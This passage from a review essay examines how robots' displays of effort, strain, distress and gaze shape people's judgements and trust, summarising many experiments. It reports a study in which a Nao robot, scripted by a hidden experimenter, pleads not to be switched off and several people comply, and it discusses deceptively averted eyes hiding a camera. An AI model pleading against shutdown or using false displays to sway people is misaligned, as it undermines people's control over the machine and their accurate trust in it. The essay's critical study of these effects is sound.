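Buell and Norton studied signs of effort in ordinary websites, which have no body or face. They use the term "labor illusion" for a display of work that makes people value a service more. In one experiment, 118 people ran the same flight search on two simulated travel sites. Both sites returned identical results, one immediately and the other after 30 or 60 seconds. During the wait, some participants saw a changing list of the sources the site was searching and the fares it had found, while others saw only a progress bar.

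| Participants who preferred the slower site | 30-second wait | 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Work shown | 62% | 63% |
| Progress bar only | 42% | 23% |

The slow site was clearly more popular when it showed its work. It is less certain that most people prefer a slow site that shows its work to an instant one. If the groups were equal in size, about 59 people chose between those two, and a majority of 62 or 63% among so few could be due to chance.

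Buell and Norton attribute the effect to a feeling of debt. In a further experiment with 143 people, their results were consistent with a chain in which seeing the site's work made people think it had put in more effort, which made them more grateful, which in turn made them value the service more. However, they measured what they call reciprocity by asking how positive, grateful and appreciative people felt toward the company. Participants had no chance to repay the company, and any debt they felt was to the company, not the software. The measure of perceived effort also included questions about the site's expertise and the thoroughness of its search, so it partly measured cognitive trust in the site.

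The amount of work seemed to matter less than whether people could watch it. In a fourth experiment, the site searched either 3 or 36 sources and found the same best fare either way. People noticed the difference in the number of sources, but it did not significantly change how hard they thought the site had worked or how much they valued it. The site may still need to do some minimum amount of work before showing it has an effect, because showing the work made no significant difference when the site searched only 3 sources.

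All of this is bad for trust calibration. People rated one site above another that had found the same flights, so the higher rating had no basis in the results. A robot could produce the same effect by tilting its head and pausing before giving an answer its software already had. Buell and Norton did not test robots, but the stars that supposedly showed iCub working on its captchas were much the same kind of display.

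A display of effort can also backfire. Buell and Norton's fifth experiment used a simulated dating site that showed each person one "perfect match". If the photo was unattractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated it lower than people who got the same result instantly (2.47 against 3.24 on a seven-point scale). If the photo was attractive, those who had watched it work rated it higher (4.06 against 3.34), although this difference was not quite significant. People can judge a photo for themselves, so the display could not hide a poor result. They cannot check in the same way whether a flight search missed the cheapest fare or whether a robot answered a medical question correctly.

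Söderlund and colleagues looked for a similar effect in virtual agents, the chatbots and on-screen assistants that companies use for customer service. They asked 110 business students to recall one encounter with such an agent and rate it. Students who thought the agent had worked harder were more satisfied with it, and perceived effort accounted for 14% of the variation in satisfaction. This association was stronger than in two earlier studies of human employees. But satisfaction may instead affect perceived effort, since a customer who got what they wanted may remember the agent as hard-working. Students thought agents had tried harder when they remembered them as chatty, attentive and warm, so friendliness may suggest effort even when nobody designed it to. Söderlund and colleagues also warn that customers may react more angrily to poor performance from an agent that seems to be making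 an effort.

### Showing a limit that the robot really has

Signs of strain can also give people accurate information. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) wrote software for a robot arm to use when it cannot finish a task, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy. If the arm simply stops with its hand on the cup, an onlooker may not know what it was trying to do or why it stopped. The software therefore keeps the hand in place and moves the elbow, shoulder and base to imitate the movement the hand can't make. With the heavy cup, the elbow rises while the hand stays on the cup.

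Let *u* be the movement that the hand would have made and *v* the movement of another part of the robot, such as the elbow, with an angle *θ* between them. The planner looks for a smooth, collision-free motion that gives each part a high score on

|*v*| × |*u*| × (cos *θ*)^*k*

A larger *k* makes the direction of the movement matter more relative to its size. Kwon and colleagues used *k* = 3 for the motions they showed participants. At that setting, an elbow that rises straight up gets the full score, one that moves the same distance 30° off course gets 65% of it, and one that is 60° off gets 12.5%. The robot moves quickly, returns more slowly, and does this three times, because people in two preliminary studies found that version clearest.

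In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the planned motion, and half saw the robot repeatedly back away and return to the point where it got stuck. Of those who saw the planned motion, 95% picked the correct goal, compared with 60% of the others. The planned-motion group also ranked the correct cause higher among five possible explanations, about second on average compared with third for the other group. One of the other four explanations, that the robot was not strong enough, was also reasonable. The three wrong ones were a breakdown such as a flat battery or a crash, not knowing how to do the task, and waiting for permission.

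Participants then saw the other version and compared the two robots. They rated the one with the planned motion as more trustworthy, wanted to help it more, and were more willing to work with it in future, even though both had failed at the same task. This need not be overtrust, since it is reasonable to prefer a partner whose failures you can understand, and someone who knows that the cup was too heavy can lift it themselves. Kwon and colleagues hope that such motions will also help people judge what else a robot can do, but they did not test this. A test would ask participants to predict which other objects the robot could lift, and compare the predictions with its real strength.

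The robot's strain is still a performance, like the captcha animation. The software has already registered that the cup won't move, and raising the elbow doesn't help lift it. But unlike the captcha's stars, which stood for work that nobody was doing, the raised elbow is a state-linked cue acted out in a human style, since the robot really can't lift the weight.

### A slump at 15% battery, and the same slump on a timer

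Suppose a care-home robot runs for four hours on a full charge, and its battery drains steadily. One version slumps for the last 36 minutes, once its charge has fallen to 15%. Another slumps for 3 minutes in every 20, whatever its charge. Both are slumped 15% of the time, so a resident who looks in at random moments will see the posture equally often in each version.

Before looking at either robot, the resident should assume a 15% chance that its battery is below 15%. Seeing the first robot slumped raises that chance to 100%, and seeing it upright lowers it to zero. The second robot's posture leaves the chance at 15%, because its timer is unrelated to its battery level.

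| What a resident might conclude from the slump | Triggered at 15% charge | On a timer |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is low | Correct | No better than a guess |
| It will stop within 36 minutes unless it charges | Correct | No better than a guess |
| It will recover if it stands still for a while | Wrong, unless it is on its charger | Wrong: the posture will change, but the charge won't rise |
| It is more likely to drop the next tray | Only if low charge weakens its motors | No reason to think so |
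| It feels tired | Wrong | Wrong |

A tired person gets clumsier and recovers by sitting down, but a robot may carry a tray as steadily at 15% charge as at 90%, and standing idle away from its charger only drains it further. So even a slump linked to battery level can mislead a resident who interprets it as human fatigue. The resident would be right that the battery is low, but might take over jobs the robot could still do well, which is undertrust. A clear battery symbol on the robot's chest would give the same information without suggesting clumsiness, though it might be harder to notice from across the room.

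Experience with one robot can also mislead people about another. A resident who has learned from the first version that a slump means an empty battery would send the second version to charge when its battery was, on average, still half full.

Adding the timed slump to the first robot to make it seem livelier would make its slump a less accurate sign of a low battery. The robot would slump whenever its battery was low and also for 15% of the rest of the time. The chance that a slumped robot had a low battery would then be 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15), or about 54%, so nearly half the trips would be unnecessary if a resident fetched the charger every time.

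## What do displays of sadness, fear and pain lead people to do?

Someone may fetch a robot's charger when they see it slump. Designers can also make robots whimper, plead or weep. Yasuhara and Takehara (2023), in *Robots with tears can convey enhanced sadness and elicit support intentions*, mention a robot from a Japanese university that sheds tears from sacs in its eyes.

A person who sees a robot cry might say it looks sad, feel sorry for it, or give up part of an evening to keep it company. Any of these can happen without the others. People can see that a cartoon dog is sad without feeling anything, and they can feel sorry for a robot and still switch it off. Ratings of how sad a robot looks are the easiest of the three responses to collect, so there is much more evidence about them than about what people will give up for a robot.

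### Rating a robot as sad or in pain

Yasuhara and Takehara took photographs of four robots other than the weeping robot and added tears with Photoshop. Fifty Japanese students saw each robot with and without tears and rated how strongly it was experiencing six emotions, from 0 to 100. The average sadness rating was 77 with tears and below 50 without them (*d* = 3.42, more than four times the conventional threshold for a large effect). Tears also raised the ratings for fear (*d* = 1.27) and slightly lowered those for happiness.

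The effect is so large partly because the two pictures showed the same robot and differed only in the tears, which are a familiar sign of sadness. The students could have given these ratings without believing that a robot can be sad.

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, came closer to asking what people believe. They followed up *The Harm-Made Mind*, which found that people attribute more of a mind to a robot, a corpse or a vegetative patient after observing someone harm it on purpose. In two online experiments, with 429 and 677 people, participants read about a robot called George. In some versions George could detect and show emotions, and in others it had no emotional abilities. Its caretaker either oiled its circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Participants then rated their agreement that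 George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | Oiled | Stabbed |
|---|---|---|
| No emotional abilities, experiment 1 | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| Shows emotions, experiment 1 | 2.61 | 2.95 |
| No emotional abilities, experiment 2 | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| Shows emotions, experiment 2 | 2.14 | 2.73 |

Harm raised the ratings a little, and emotional abilities raised them more. But all the averages were well below 4, the midpoint, so most people still disagreed that George could feel pain, though less firmly.

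*Differential Facial Articulacy in Robots and Humans Elicit Different Levels of Responsiveness* (Konijn and Hoorn, 2020) reported much higher ratings. Each of the 265 participants watched a one-minute video of an actress, of Alice (a robot with a flexible, humanlike face) or of Nao (a small humanoid whose face can't move). In half the videos someone hugged and caressed the character, and in the rest someone slapped, strangled and suffocated it. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether it had been in pain, afraid, sad and so on. After the mistreatment, the average rating was 4.50 for the actress, 3.99 for Alice and 3.67 for Nao.

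There are two reasons to discount these ratings as evidence that viewers believed the robot was in pain. First, Konijn and Hoorn reverse-scored two of the six items, which asked whether the character had felt pleasure or felt relaxed. A viewer who thought the robot felt nothing, and answered 1 to every item, would still have scored 2.33. Second, "Alice was in pain" may be true only of the character in the video, whereas Wieringa and colleagues asked what the robot was capable of.

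### Feeling something oneself

Konijn and Hoorn also asked viewers about their own feelings. They added up the answers to ten items, such as "upset" and "guilty", to score negative feelings from 10 to 50.

| Viewers' negative feelings | After kind treatment | After mistreatment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actress | 13.98 | 21.47 | 7.49 |
| Alice | 15.49 | 19.36 | 3.87 |
| Nao | 16.14 | 18.86 | 2.72 |

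People were at most about half as upset by watching a robot suffer as by watching a person suffer. The increase in upset for Nao fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.071). Konijn and Hoorn conclude that a more expressive face produces a stronger response. Their data on how much pain viewers attributed to the robots support this, but the data on viewers' own feelings provide little support. The increases in upset for Alice and Nao differ by about one point, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Viewers' empathy did not differ significantly between the two robots. Alice also looks more human than Nao overall, so its flexible face may not explain the difference in attributed pain.

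Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, describe a study in which people showed bodily signs of distress (physiological arousal) while watching a video of someone torturing Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot. In a brain-imaging study, the mistreatment of Pleo and of a human produced similar activity in regions involved in emotion. Konijn and Hoorn warn against concluding that people respond the same way to both, because a study that finds no difference may have had too few participants to detect one.

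Like the students who held a fast-breathing plush robot, these viewers did not have to decide what to do about the robot's apparent distress.

### Leaving a robot on because it asked

In their second study, Yasuhara and Takehara told 56 students that a robot was about to be dismantled or was leaving the family that had rented it. When the robot was pictured with tears, students agreed more with statements such as "I would offer support to this robot" (*d* = 1.05). Tears made the robot seem warmer and more helpless and made students feel closer to it. These changes statistically accounted for part of the effect. Human tears seem to work in much the same way. However, agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and Yasuhara and Takehara say it is unclear whether such intentions lead to actual help.

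In a study by Horstmann and colleagues, 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a real Nao robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter chose the robot's replies from a script. A voice on a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, Nao responded "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

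Thirteen of the 43 people whose Nao pleaded not to be switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 42, so the plea clearly had an effect, but its size is uncertain. Nao had joked and talked about its birthday in some conversations and been strictly businesslike in others, but this made no significant difference to whether people switched it off.

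Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight wrote that they felt sorry for it and six that they did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or afraid of doing something wrong. The plea combined a display of fear with an ordinary request. Some people might have complied with a calm "please leave me on", but the study did not include that condition.

Participants also gave up nothing by leaving Nao on. Leaving it on may even have been easier than switching it off, since about half of those who tried to switch it off needed more than one attempt. Most people who heard the plea (30 of 43) still tried to switch the robot off.

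Horstmann and colleagues also timed how long people waited before trying.

| Average wait in seconds | Robot silent | Robot pleaded |
|---|---|---|
| After a friendly conversation | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| After a businesslike conversation | 4.3 | 14.4 |

A long wait is poor evidence of pity. Horstmann and colleagues predicted that people would wait longest for the friendly robot, as they should if hesitation came from affection, but found the opposite. They suggest that an emotional outburst from a businesslike machine confused people, who needed time to make sense of it. That is plausible, but the averages imply that the 14.4 seconds came from only 14 people, and their waits varied so much that a few very long ones could have produced that figure.

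### Acting at a cost

People may feel sorry for a robot and hurt it anyway when someone in authority tells them to. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which a robot took the place of the person supposedly receiving electric shocks. The participants showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a human victim. In another study, every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. Most giggled or laughed as they did it, possibly from tension.

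Some people are keen to hit a robot. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, researchers told participants to hit a robot, then excused them from doing it. One participant said afterwards that the prospect had been exciting, adding, "I wanted to be the first to properly break it."

Marieke Wieringa's doctoral research at Radboud University in the Netherlands offers the best evidence that a display of pain can make people give something up. The university's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* described the work shortly before Wieringa was due to defend the thesis in November 2024. In some tests, participants had to shake a robot violently. Sometimes it did not react, and sometimes it responded with pitiful sounds and other signs that people associate with pain. Participants were less willing to shake it again if it had seemed to suffer, and Wieringa says people feel guiltier about mistreating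 a robot that can simulate distress.

In one test, participants could do a boring task or shake a robot, and the longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most people were willing to shake a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds. The task may have been turning pegs, since *The Peg-Turning Dilemma* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2023) had presented a framework for measuring altruistic behaviour toward robots.

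This result is stronger than the one with the off switch, because people had to give up some time to spare the robot and most of them did. But the university's account gives no sample sizes or percentages, so it is hard to say how much stronger. People might also have chosen the boring task just to avoid the unpleasant sound of whimpering. The reported guilt counts against this, since an unpleasant sound alone would not usually make people feel guilty. Repeating the experiment with a robot that made an equally unpleasant but mechanical noise when shaken would help to show whether people were sparing the robot or avoiding the noise.

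None of these experiments measured trust, or whether people's trust matched the robot's abilities. The off-switch study comes closest to measuring reliance, because some people acted on Nao's claim to be scared. That claim was false, and they had no way to check it during their ten minutes with the robot.

### Why knowing that it is a robot does not remove the response

Hardly anyone in these studies can have thought the robot was alive. Konijn and Hoorn explain the response by two parallel processes that the brain uses to handle emotional information. A fast one reacts at once to a pained face, while a slower one lets people recognize that the face belongs to a machine. The fast process can take control for a while, as when someone jumps at a horror film. On this account, people always know that "it is just a robot", but that knowledge becomes less prominent and stops seeming relevant.

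Konijn and Hoorn call their results indirect evidence for that explanation, but their experiment did not test it, since they did not measure what viewers were aware of during the video. Viewers might have been upset while fully aware that Alice was a machine. Clark and Fischer's idea that people treat a robot as a depicted character would predict this, since people cry at plays without forgetting that they are in a theatre.

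Some people may also spare a robot because they think a good person wouldn't hurt it. A 21-year-old who left Nao on wrote that "as a good human" you do not want to make anything or anyone afraid. Consistent with this, participants in Wieringa and colleagues' experiments rated stabbing George as clearly wrong, at 2.33 in the first and 2.72 in the second, on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). Whether George could show emotions did not significantly affect these ratings, although it did affect how much pain participants thought George could feel. So people can object to hurting a robot without being convinced that it feels pain. Participants may also have objected to the caretaker's motive, which in the first experiment was envy of George's creator, or to the damage to an expensive machine.

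The weaker claim, that people respond to a robot's distress even though they know it feels nothing, therefore has reasonable support, but it is not proven, because the people who gave low ratings for pain were not the same people who acted kindly. A minority were less sure than the averages suggest that George felt nothing, and if a similar minority took part in the off-switch study, they could have been the 30% who left Nao on. This explains the boring task less well, because most people chose it. To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask the same people what they believe and then give them a choice in which kindness to the robot requires a sacrifice.

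Knowing that a robot is a machine probably weakens people's response, even if it does not remove it. People felt less for the robots than for the actress, and far more of them gave the maximum shock to a robot than to a person. Attitudes toward robots also matter, since the plea in the off-switch study did not significantly delay people who had strongly negative views of them.

### Could companies profit from pity?

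Wieringa expects that organisations will sooner or later exploit these responses. The university's article gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet that many people became obsessed with feeding. Wieringa asks what would happen if a company sold a new version that owners had to pay to feed, and wants governments to regulate when robots and chatbots may express emotions.

The boring-task result makes this worry credible, since people who give up time to stop a robot whimpering might also give up money. Yasuhara and Takehara cite earlier research in which emotional displays led to larger donations and more generous offers in a bargaining game. But sitting through a few minutes of boredom in a laboratory is very different from paying a monthly fee. Owners might get used to the whimpering, or resent it and put the robot away. A lonely owner who has grown attached to the robot over months,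 though, might find it much harder to refuse than a student who met it ten minutes ago.

A display of distress can mislead people even when it is linked to a real condition of the machine. If a robot pet whimpered whenever its owner's subscription lapsed, the whimper would accurately signal the lapse. It would still mislead the owner about what was at stake, because it would suggest that an animal was going hungry when in fact a company was losing income.

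Wieringa does not want a complete ban, and suggests that therapeutic robots could use emotions to help people process certain things. Similarly, Yasuhara and Takehara say the developer of the weeping robot intends it for remote counselling and for relieving stress, by making it easier for people to cry in its company. Their experiments don't show that it would help, because they measured how people rated a picture of a crying robot, not whether anyone felt better.

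Displays of pain might also discourage abuse. Most participants in Wieringa's research agreed that a robot should respond realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violence is unacceptable. The shaking tests suggest that this response protects the robot, at least from people who did not want to hurt it. It might encourage someone who enjoys getting a reaction.

Some philosophers argue that cruelty to robots could harden people toward animals and other humans, as Kant thought cruelty to animals did. Wieringa and colleagues say there is little evidence on this, though they found that readers judged Dr. Richardson to be less kind and helpful in general after the stabbing. Those judgments could be wrong, and they don't show that hurting a robot changes a person's character.

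There is a stronger case for letting a robot cry out when someone kicks it than for letting it plead when someone tries to cancel a subscription. Both would work by making people feel guilty, but the person kicking the robot can avoid the guilt just by stopping, while the subscriber has to keep paying.

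## What does a robot's gaze make people believe and do?

Few robots whimper or cry, but most robots with a head can turn it toward people, and many have eyes. People watch each other's eyes to learn what others are paying attention to, what they know and what they will do next. They treat a robot's eyes in much the same way, although these are a less reliable guide.

Admoni and Scassellati, in *Social Eye Gaze in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish several kinds of gaze. Mutual gaze is eye contact. According to *Toward an Attentive Robotic Architecture*, it signals that a partner is attentive and ready to interact. In joint attention, two parties attend to the same object. They may make eye contact first, look at the object, then make eye contact again to check that they both saw it. Averted gaze is a glance away from the other's face, for instance while thinking.

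| Kind of gaze | What it suggests about a person | How that can be wrong about a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual | They see you and are attending to you | The head may be facing a preset point, with no face detected |
| Joint | They know which object you mean | The software may not have recognised the object |
| Averted | They can't see you well at the moment | A camera elsewhere may still have you in view |

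People may overestimate or underestimate what a robot perceives when they judge by where it faces. A care-home resident who points at a cup while the robot faces it may wrongly assume that the robot knows which cup to fetch, and so trust it too much. They may also wrongly assume that a robot facing the wall can't see them getting dressed.

### Eyes that do not see

Some robots, such as iCub, have cameras in their eyes. In *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, iCub's software used these cameras to find the participant's eyes before making eye contact. When the software found none, the robot looked straight at a preset point, level with where a seated person's eyes should be. The participant could have the same experience of eye contact in both cases, even though the robot had detected their eyes only in the first.

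Other robots have eyes that are only decorative. ISPR's *Googly eyes on robots* discusses one of these, a tall roving robot called Marty with googly eyes stuck on it, and notes that people can respond socially to such eyes. PsyPost describes experiments by Linnunsalo in which people attributed more of a mind to robots pictured with eyes, crediting them with more ability to act and to feel than robots without eyes. The difference also appeared on an implicit test, which makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. However, the experiments used still images, and all the participants came from Western countries.

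Decorative eyes can mislead people about where a robot's camera is (LOVOT's is in its horn) and how much it sees. *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an interview study in which a robot's humanoid shape led people to believe wrongly that its camera worked like human eyes and couldn't see objects behind the robot's back.

Even a camera inside the robot's eyes may record more than its gaze suggests. If the lens covers 120 degrees, a person straight ahead stays in the picture until the head has turned more than 60 degrees, so a polite glance to one side would not take them out of view. If the camera is in the chest, turning the head does not change the picture.

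*Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) places this problem in a wider argument about privacy in the home. In its example, as the philosopher John Danaher retells it in *Robot Betrayal*, a social robot's eyes appear to look away from the user while a hidden video camera records the user. The averted eyes suggest that the robot has stopped watching, so the user may stop being careful. The example has become a standard illustration of dishonest anthropomorphism, the use of humanlike features in ways that mislead people about what a machine is or does. Kaminski and colleagues list "honest anthropomorphism" among five principles for designing home robots.

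The example is hypothetical, and how much people's behaviour would change is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from Caine, Šabanović and Carter, in *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors in a Home*, who compared a plain camera, a stationary robot and a mobile robot as ways of monitoring older people. Participants took more steps to protect their privacy in front of the camera than in front of the mobile robot, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A robot's body may therefore make people less guarded. But a mobile robot differs from a camera in many ways besides having a face, so the result can't be attributed to its eyes.

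Windl and colleagues asked 22 people in focus groups how a home robot might signal the state of its camera, microphone and internet connection. Some suggested that the robot cover its eyes with its hands to show that it had stopped watching, though this would not block the camera if the eyes were only decorative. One participant found the gesture absurd: "Just turn off your camera, dude!" Others preferred measures that physically block the sensor, such as a shutter or turning the camera away, because these require less trust in the manufacturer.

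Windl and colleagues drew 86 signals from the groups' ideas and tested them in an online survey of 1,720 people. Each person read a description of one signal and rated it on qualities such as trust and clarity. Most signals scored about equally well. But the survey measured how convincing people found a description, and a false signal could be as convincing as a true one.

### Looking where the bottle will be

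Gaze can also help people predict a robot's movements. In *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, Moon, Zheng and colleagues first watched people hand each other bottles of water. In 68% of 120 handovers, the giver looked at where the handover would happen and never made eye contact. In another 13%, the giver looked there and then up at the receiver's face as the receiver touched the bottle.

The researchers programmed both patterns into a PR2, a humanoid robot with a head that turns and tilts. The robot picked up a bottle, brought it in front of its body and held it out, which always took about two seconds. In a control condition, the robot kept its head pointed at the ground while its arm reached forward. The analysis included the 96 of 102 participants who followed the instructions. A light curtain at the edge of the table recorded when each person's hand crossed it.

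| Where the robot looked as it held out the bottle | Average time of reach | Relative to the arm stopping |
|---|---|---|
| At the ground | 2.54 s | 0.52 s after |
| At the handover point | 1.91 s | 0.11 s before |
| At the handover point, then at the person's face | 2.26 s | 0.24 s after |

People reached 0.63 seconds earlier when the robot looked at the handover point than when it looked at the ground. This is a large effect, nearly one standard deviation by a rough calculation from the published figures. When the robot also made eye contact, reaching times did not differ significantly from those in either of the other conditions. Moon and colleagues suggest that some people may have begun to reach, then stopped to return the robot's look.

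The bottle did arrive where the robot was looking, but it is less clear that people used the robot's gaze to work out the place. The handover point never changed, and the outstretched arm also showed where it was. The head stayed still in the control condition, so people may have taken head movement as a signal to start. Testing a robot that looked at the wrong place would help separate these explanations, and Moon and colleagues ask what would happen in that case.

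The benefit may also shrink with practice. People reached earlier in their second handover than in their first, whatever the robot did, so the comparison uses only first handovers. Twelve people said they noticed no difference between the robot's behaviours.

An earlier reach isn't always better, because a gaze that correctly shows people where a bottle is going may mislead them about when they can take it. Many robots control their grip on the assumption that the arm has stopped before anyone takes the object. Someone who reaches too soon may have to tug at a bottle the robot isn't ready to release, and Moon and colleagues warn that this could damage the object or cause a drop.

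Participants were also asked which handover they preferred. Of the 32 who compared eye contact with the robot looking only at the handover point, 21 preferred eye contact. If people had chosen at random, a result at least this favourable to eye contact would occur about 5.5% of the time. The researchers made nine such comparisons across three questions, so this is weak evidence that people like eye contact during a handover.

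### Looking away during a conversation

Bilge Mutlu, whose University of Wisconsin team studies robot gaze, said in Science Update's *Robot Gaze Aversion* (2018) that people don't interrupt a robot while it is looking away. The team found that people were most comfortable talking to robots that glanced away as people typically do.

If the robot's software has another sentence ready, a glance away during a pause correctly indicates that the robot hasn't finished. But people may also take the glance as a sign of thought. Popular Science's *Robots Seem More Thoughtful If They Glance Away While They Talk* describes an experiment by the Wisconsin researchers in which Nao robots that looked away while talking seemed more thoughtful than ones that did not. The researchers attributed this to people's habit of looking away to put a thought together without the distraction of a face. A Nao doesn't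 need to look away for this reason, so its glance can mislead people about how much thought went into the answer.

### Being looked at after telling a lie

People also find meaning in a look that predicts nothing useful. In *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction* (Schellen, Bossi and Wykowska, 2021), participants saw the robot iCub on a laptop screen, in what they were told was a video call. The robot tried to repeat a sequence of colours and was right about half the time. After each attempt, the participant told it whether it had been right.

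Participants earned €0.05 for honest feedback. If they lied, they earned €0.15 if the lie went undetected and lost €0.15 if iCub "caught" them, which happened at random one time in three. Lying therefore paid an average of (2/3 × €0.15) − (1/3 × €0.15) = €0.05, the same as telling the truth. After the feedback, iCub either looked up at the participant or looked to one side. Where it looked did not affect whether it caught the lie.

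The 30 people in the analysis told the truth 73% of the time. When the robot looked at them after they lied, they were more likely to tell the truth on the next trial than when it looked away (p = 0.025). Its gaze made no significant difference after they told the truth (p = 0.41). A separate test confirmed that the effect of the robot's gaze depended on whether the person had just lied or told the truth (p = 0.031). The result after lies is exactly at the threshold that Schellen and colleagues set to account for running two tests, so it needs repeating with more people.

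Afterwards, 23 of the 33 people recruited said the robot had looked up to convey doubt or suspicion. Schellen and colleagues consider the look uninformative, so they treat this meaning as one that people supplied themselves. But the researchers had programmed iCub to look up after two thirds of lies and only one third of truthful answers. Someone who noticed that pattern had a reason to think the look was a response to lying, even though the look did not affect their pay.

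Many of the lies may also have been kind, because people lied more often when the robot had made a mistake, telling it that it had been right. A look that seems to express doubt might discourage such flattery without affecting theft or fraud. Participants' heart rate and skin conductance did not differ significantly between lies and truthful answers. Only 17 of the 33 participants believed the video was live.

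A doctoral thesis by Petisca explored the same question by studying when people cheat. People cheated less when a robot did nothing but gaze at them, but not when they saw a video of a robot looking at them. A robot that showed it was aware of what the person was doing also reduced cheating. These results fit the idea that people behave better when they think someone might notice, but they don't explain why the iCub on a laptop screen had an effect.

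### Pupil size

Pupil size is a subtler cue than gaze direction. In research on people, larger pupils have made faces seem more trustworthy and have discouraged others from lying to them. A group at Leiden University in the Netherlands tested whether this also applies to robots. Diana, Hortensius and Kret (2025) gave only preliminary results in *Can Robots Trust Us?*, but Diana (2026) summarises fuller ones in the doctoral thesis *Interactional beings*.

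The experiment involved 200 people in Europe and 75 in Japan. Each participant privately predicted the result of a coin toss, then reported whether the prediction was correct, and earned money if they said it was. Nobody could check an individual report, so the researchers could only estimate lying across a group. Honest people should be right about half the time. If a group claimed to be right 65% of the time, its members would have lied about roughly 30% of their wrong predictions, because 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.65.

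Participants played with a person, a humanlike avatar on a screen and a machine-like physical robot, each with either large or small pupils. The person, who was working with the researchers, wore special contact lenses. Pupil size affected how much participants lied to the avatar, but not to the robot or the person. Europeans lied more when the avatar had large pupils, while Japanese participants lied more when it had small ones.

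Diana suggests that Europeans saw the avatar as a partner they couldn't hurt by lying, and took its large pupils as permission to lie. Japanese participants may have been more used to artificial agents and felt watched by the avatar. These explanations came after the results, and the experiment did not test them. The experiment also did not find the effect of a human partner's pupil size that had motivated the study. This may be because the lenses blurred the partner's vision and made them seem odd or unresponsive, as participants often remarked.

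The study gives robot designers no reason yet to expect that bigger pupils will make people more honest. The physical robot had a body and was also less humanlike than the avatar, so its result doesn't show which difference mattered. The preprint *Cross-Cultural Variation in Dishonesty Toward Humans and Artificial Agents* also reports that bodily arousal followed similar patterns in both cultures, so arousal does not explain why their behaviour differed.

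### When staring backfires

The evidence of benefit is stronger for gaze that people can use to predict the robot's next move than for gaze that only suggests interest. The handover experiment found a large change in people's behavior in response to gaze that accurately indicated the robot's next move. Its main limits are that it used one simple task and people who were new to the robot.

Gaze that suggests interest mostly improves what people say about a robot. *Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations* recounts that people found iCub more engaging and humanlike when it made eye contact than when it avoided it. People also found an industrial arm more likeable when it "gazed" at them with its gripper. The honesty results concern behaviour, but greater honesty may benefit someone other than the person being watched, such as a shop whose robot stares at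 customers until they stop cheating.

A robot's eye contact can also slow people's decisions. Belkaid and colleagues (2021) had 40 people play the game of Chicken against iCub while recording their brain activity. In the game, two simulated cars drive toward each other and each player chooses whether to yield or keep going (Neuroscience News, *When Humans Play in Competition With a Humanoid Robot*). Participants had to look at the robot before each move, and the researchers varied what it did during that time (Kompatsiari, 2022). People took longer to decide when the robot met their eyes (Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia, *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions*).

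Taking longer to decide may be sensible in a game, where a player needs to think about what the opponent will do, but it is more of a problem when someone has a job to finish. The Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia warns that a robot's social signals might distract people in factories or air traffic control. Admoni and Scassellati similarly distinguish a tutoring robot, which may need frequent eye contact to show that it is attending to a pupil, from an assembly-line robot, which may do better to look at the parts.

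*Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution* describes another iCub experiment that may help explain the distraction. People's brain activity suggested that they were screening out less irrelevant information after the robot had made eye contact. One explanation is that keeping track of another agent takes attention away from the task. However, this is an inference from brain rhythms, and it doesn't show how many more mistakes, if any, a worker would make beside a robot that kept looking up.

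## Do these cues lead people to trust a robot more than it deserves?

Most experiments on breathing, effort, distress and gaze either held the robot's ability constant or gave it nothing difficult to do. They can show that a cue makes people like a robot, help it or hesitate to switch it off. To show that people trust a robot too much, an experiment also has to establish how much trust it deserves.

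### What a good test requires

Researchers need to vary both whether the robot displays the cue and whether it is reliable in the same experiment. They also need to record both what people do with the robot's advice and what they say about trusting it.

Suppose care-home residents follow 60% of the good advice they get from a robot that never moves, and 20% of the bad advice. If the robot starts nodding and smiling, those figures could change in several ways:

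| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Motionless robot | 60% | 20% |
| Expressive robot, if residents become less critical | 75% | 35% |
| Expressive robot, if residents listen more closely | 75% | 10% |
| Expressive robot, if residents take it less seriously | 45% | 5% |

If the robot gave only good advice in an experiment, the rise from 60% to 75% would be the same whether residents had become less critical or were listening more closely.

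The harm from being less critical depends on how often the robot's advice is good. If 90 of every 100 pieces of advice are good, the less critical residents follow 13.5 more good pieces and 1.5 more bad ones. If only 30 are good, they follow 4.5 more good pieces and 10.5 more bad ones.

### A charming robot that starts making mistakes

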